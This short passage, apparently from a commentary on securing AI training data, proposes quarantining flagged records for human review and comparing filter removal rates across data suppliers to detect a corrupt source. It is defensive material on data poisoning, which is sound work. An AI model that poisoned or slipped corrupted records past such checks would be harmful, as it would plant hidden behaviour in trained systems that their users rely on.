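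The NSA guidance advises organisations not to store suspicious data. It would be safer to keep flagged records but exclude them from training, so that people can check them as time allows and restore the good ones. Counting removals by source also helps. If a filter discards 1% of the records from most suppliers and 40% from one, that supplier is either corrupt or different from the others, and checking a few dozen of its records will usually show which.
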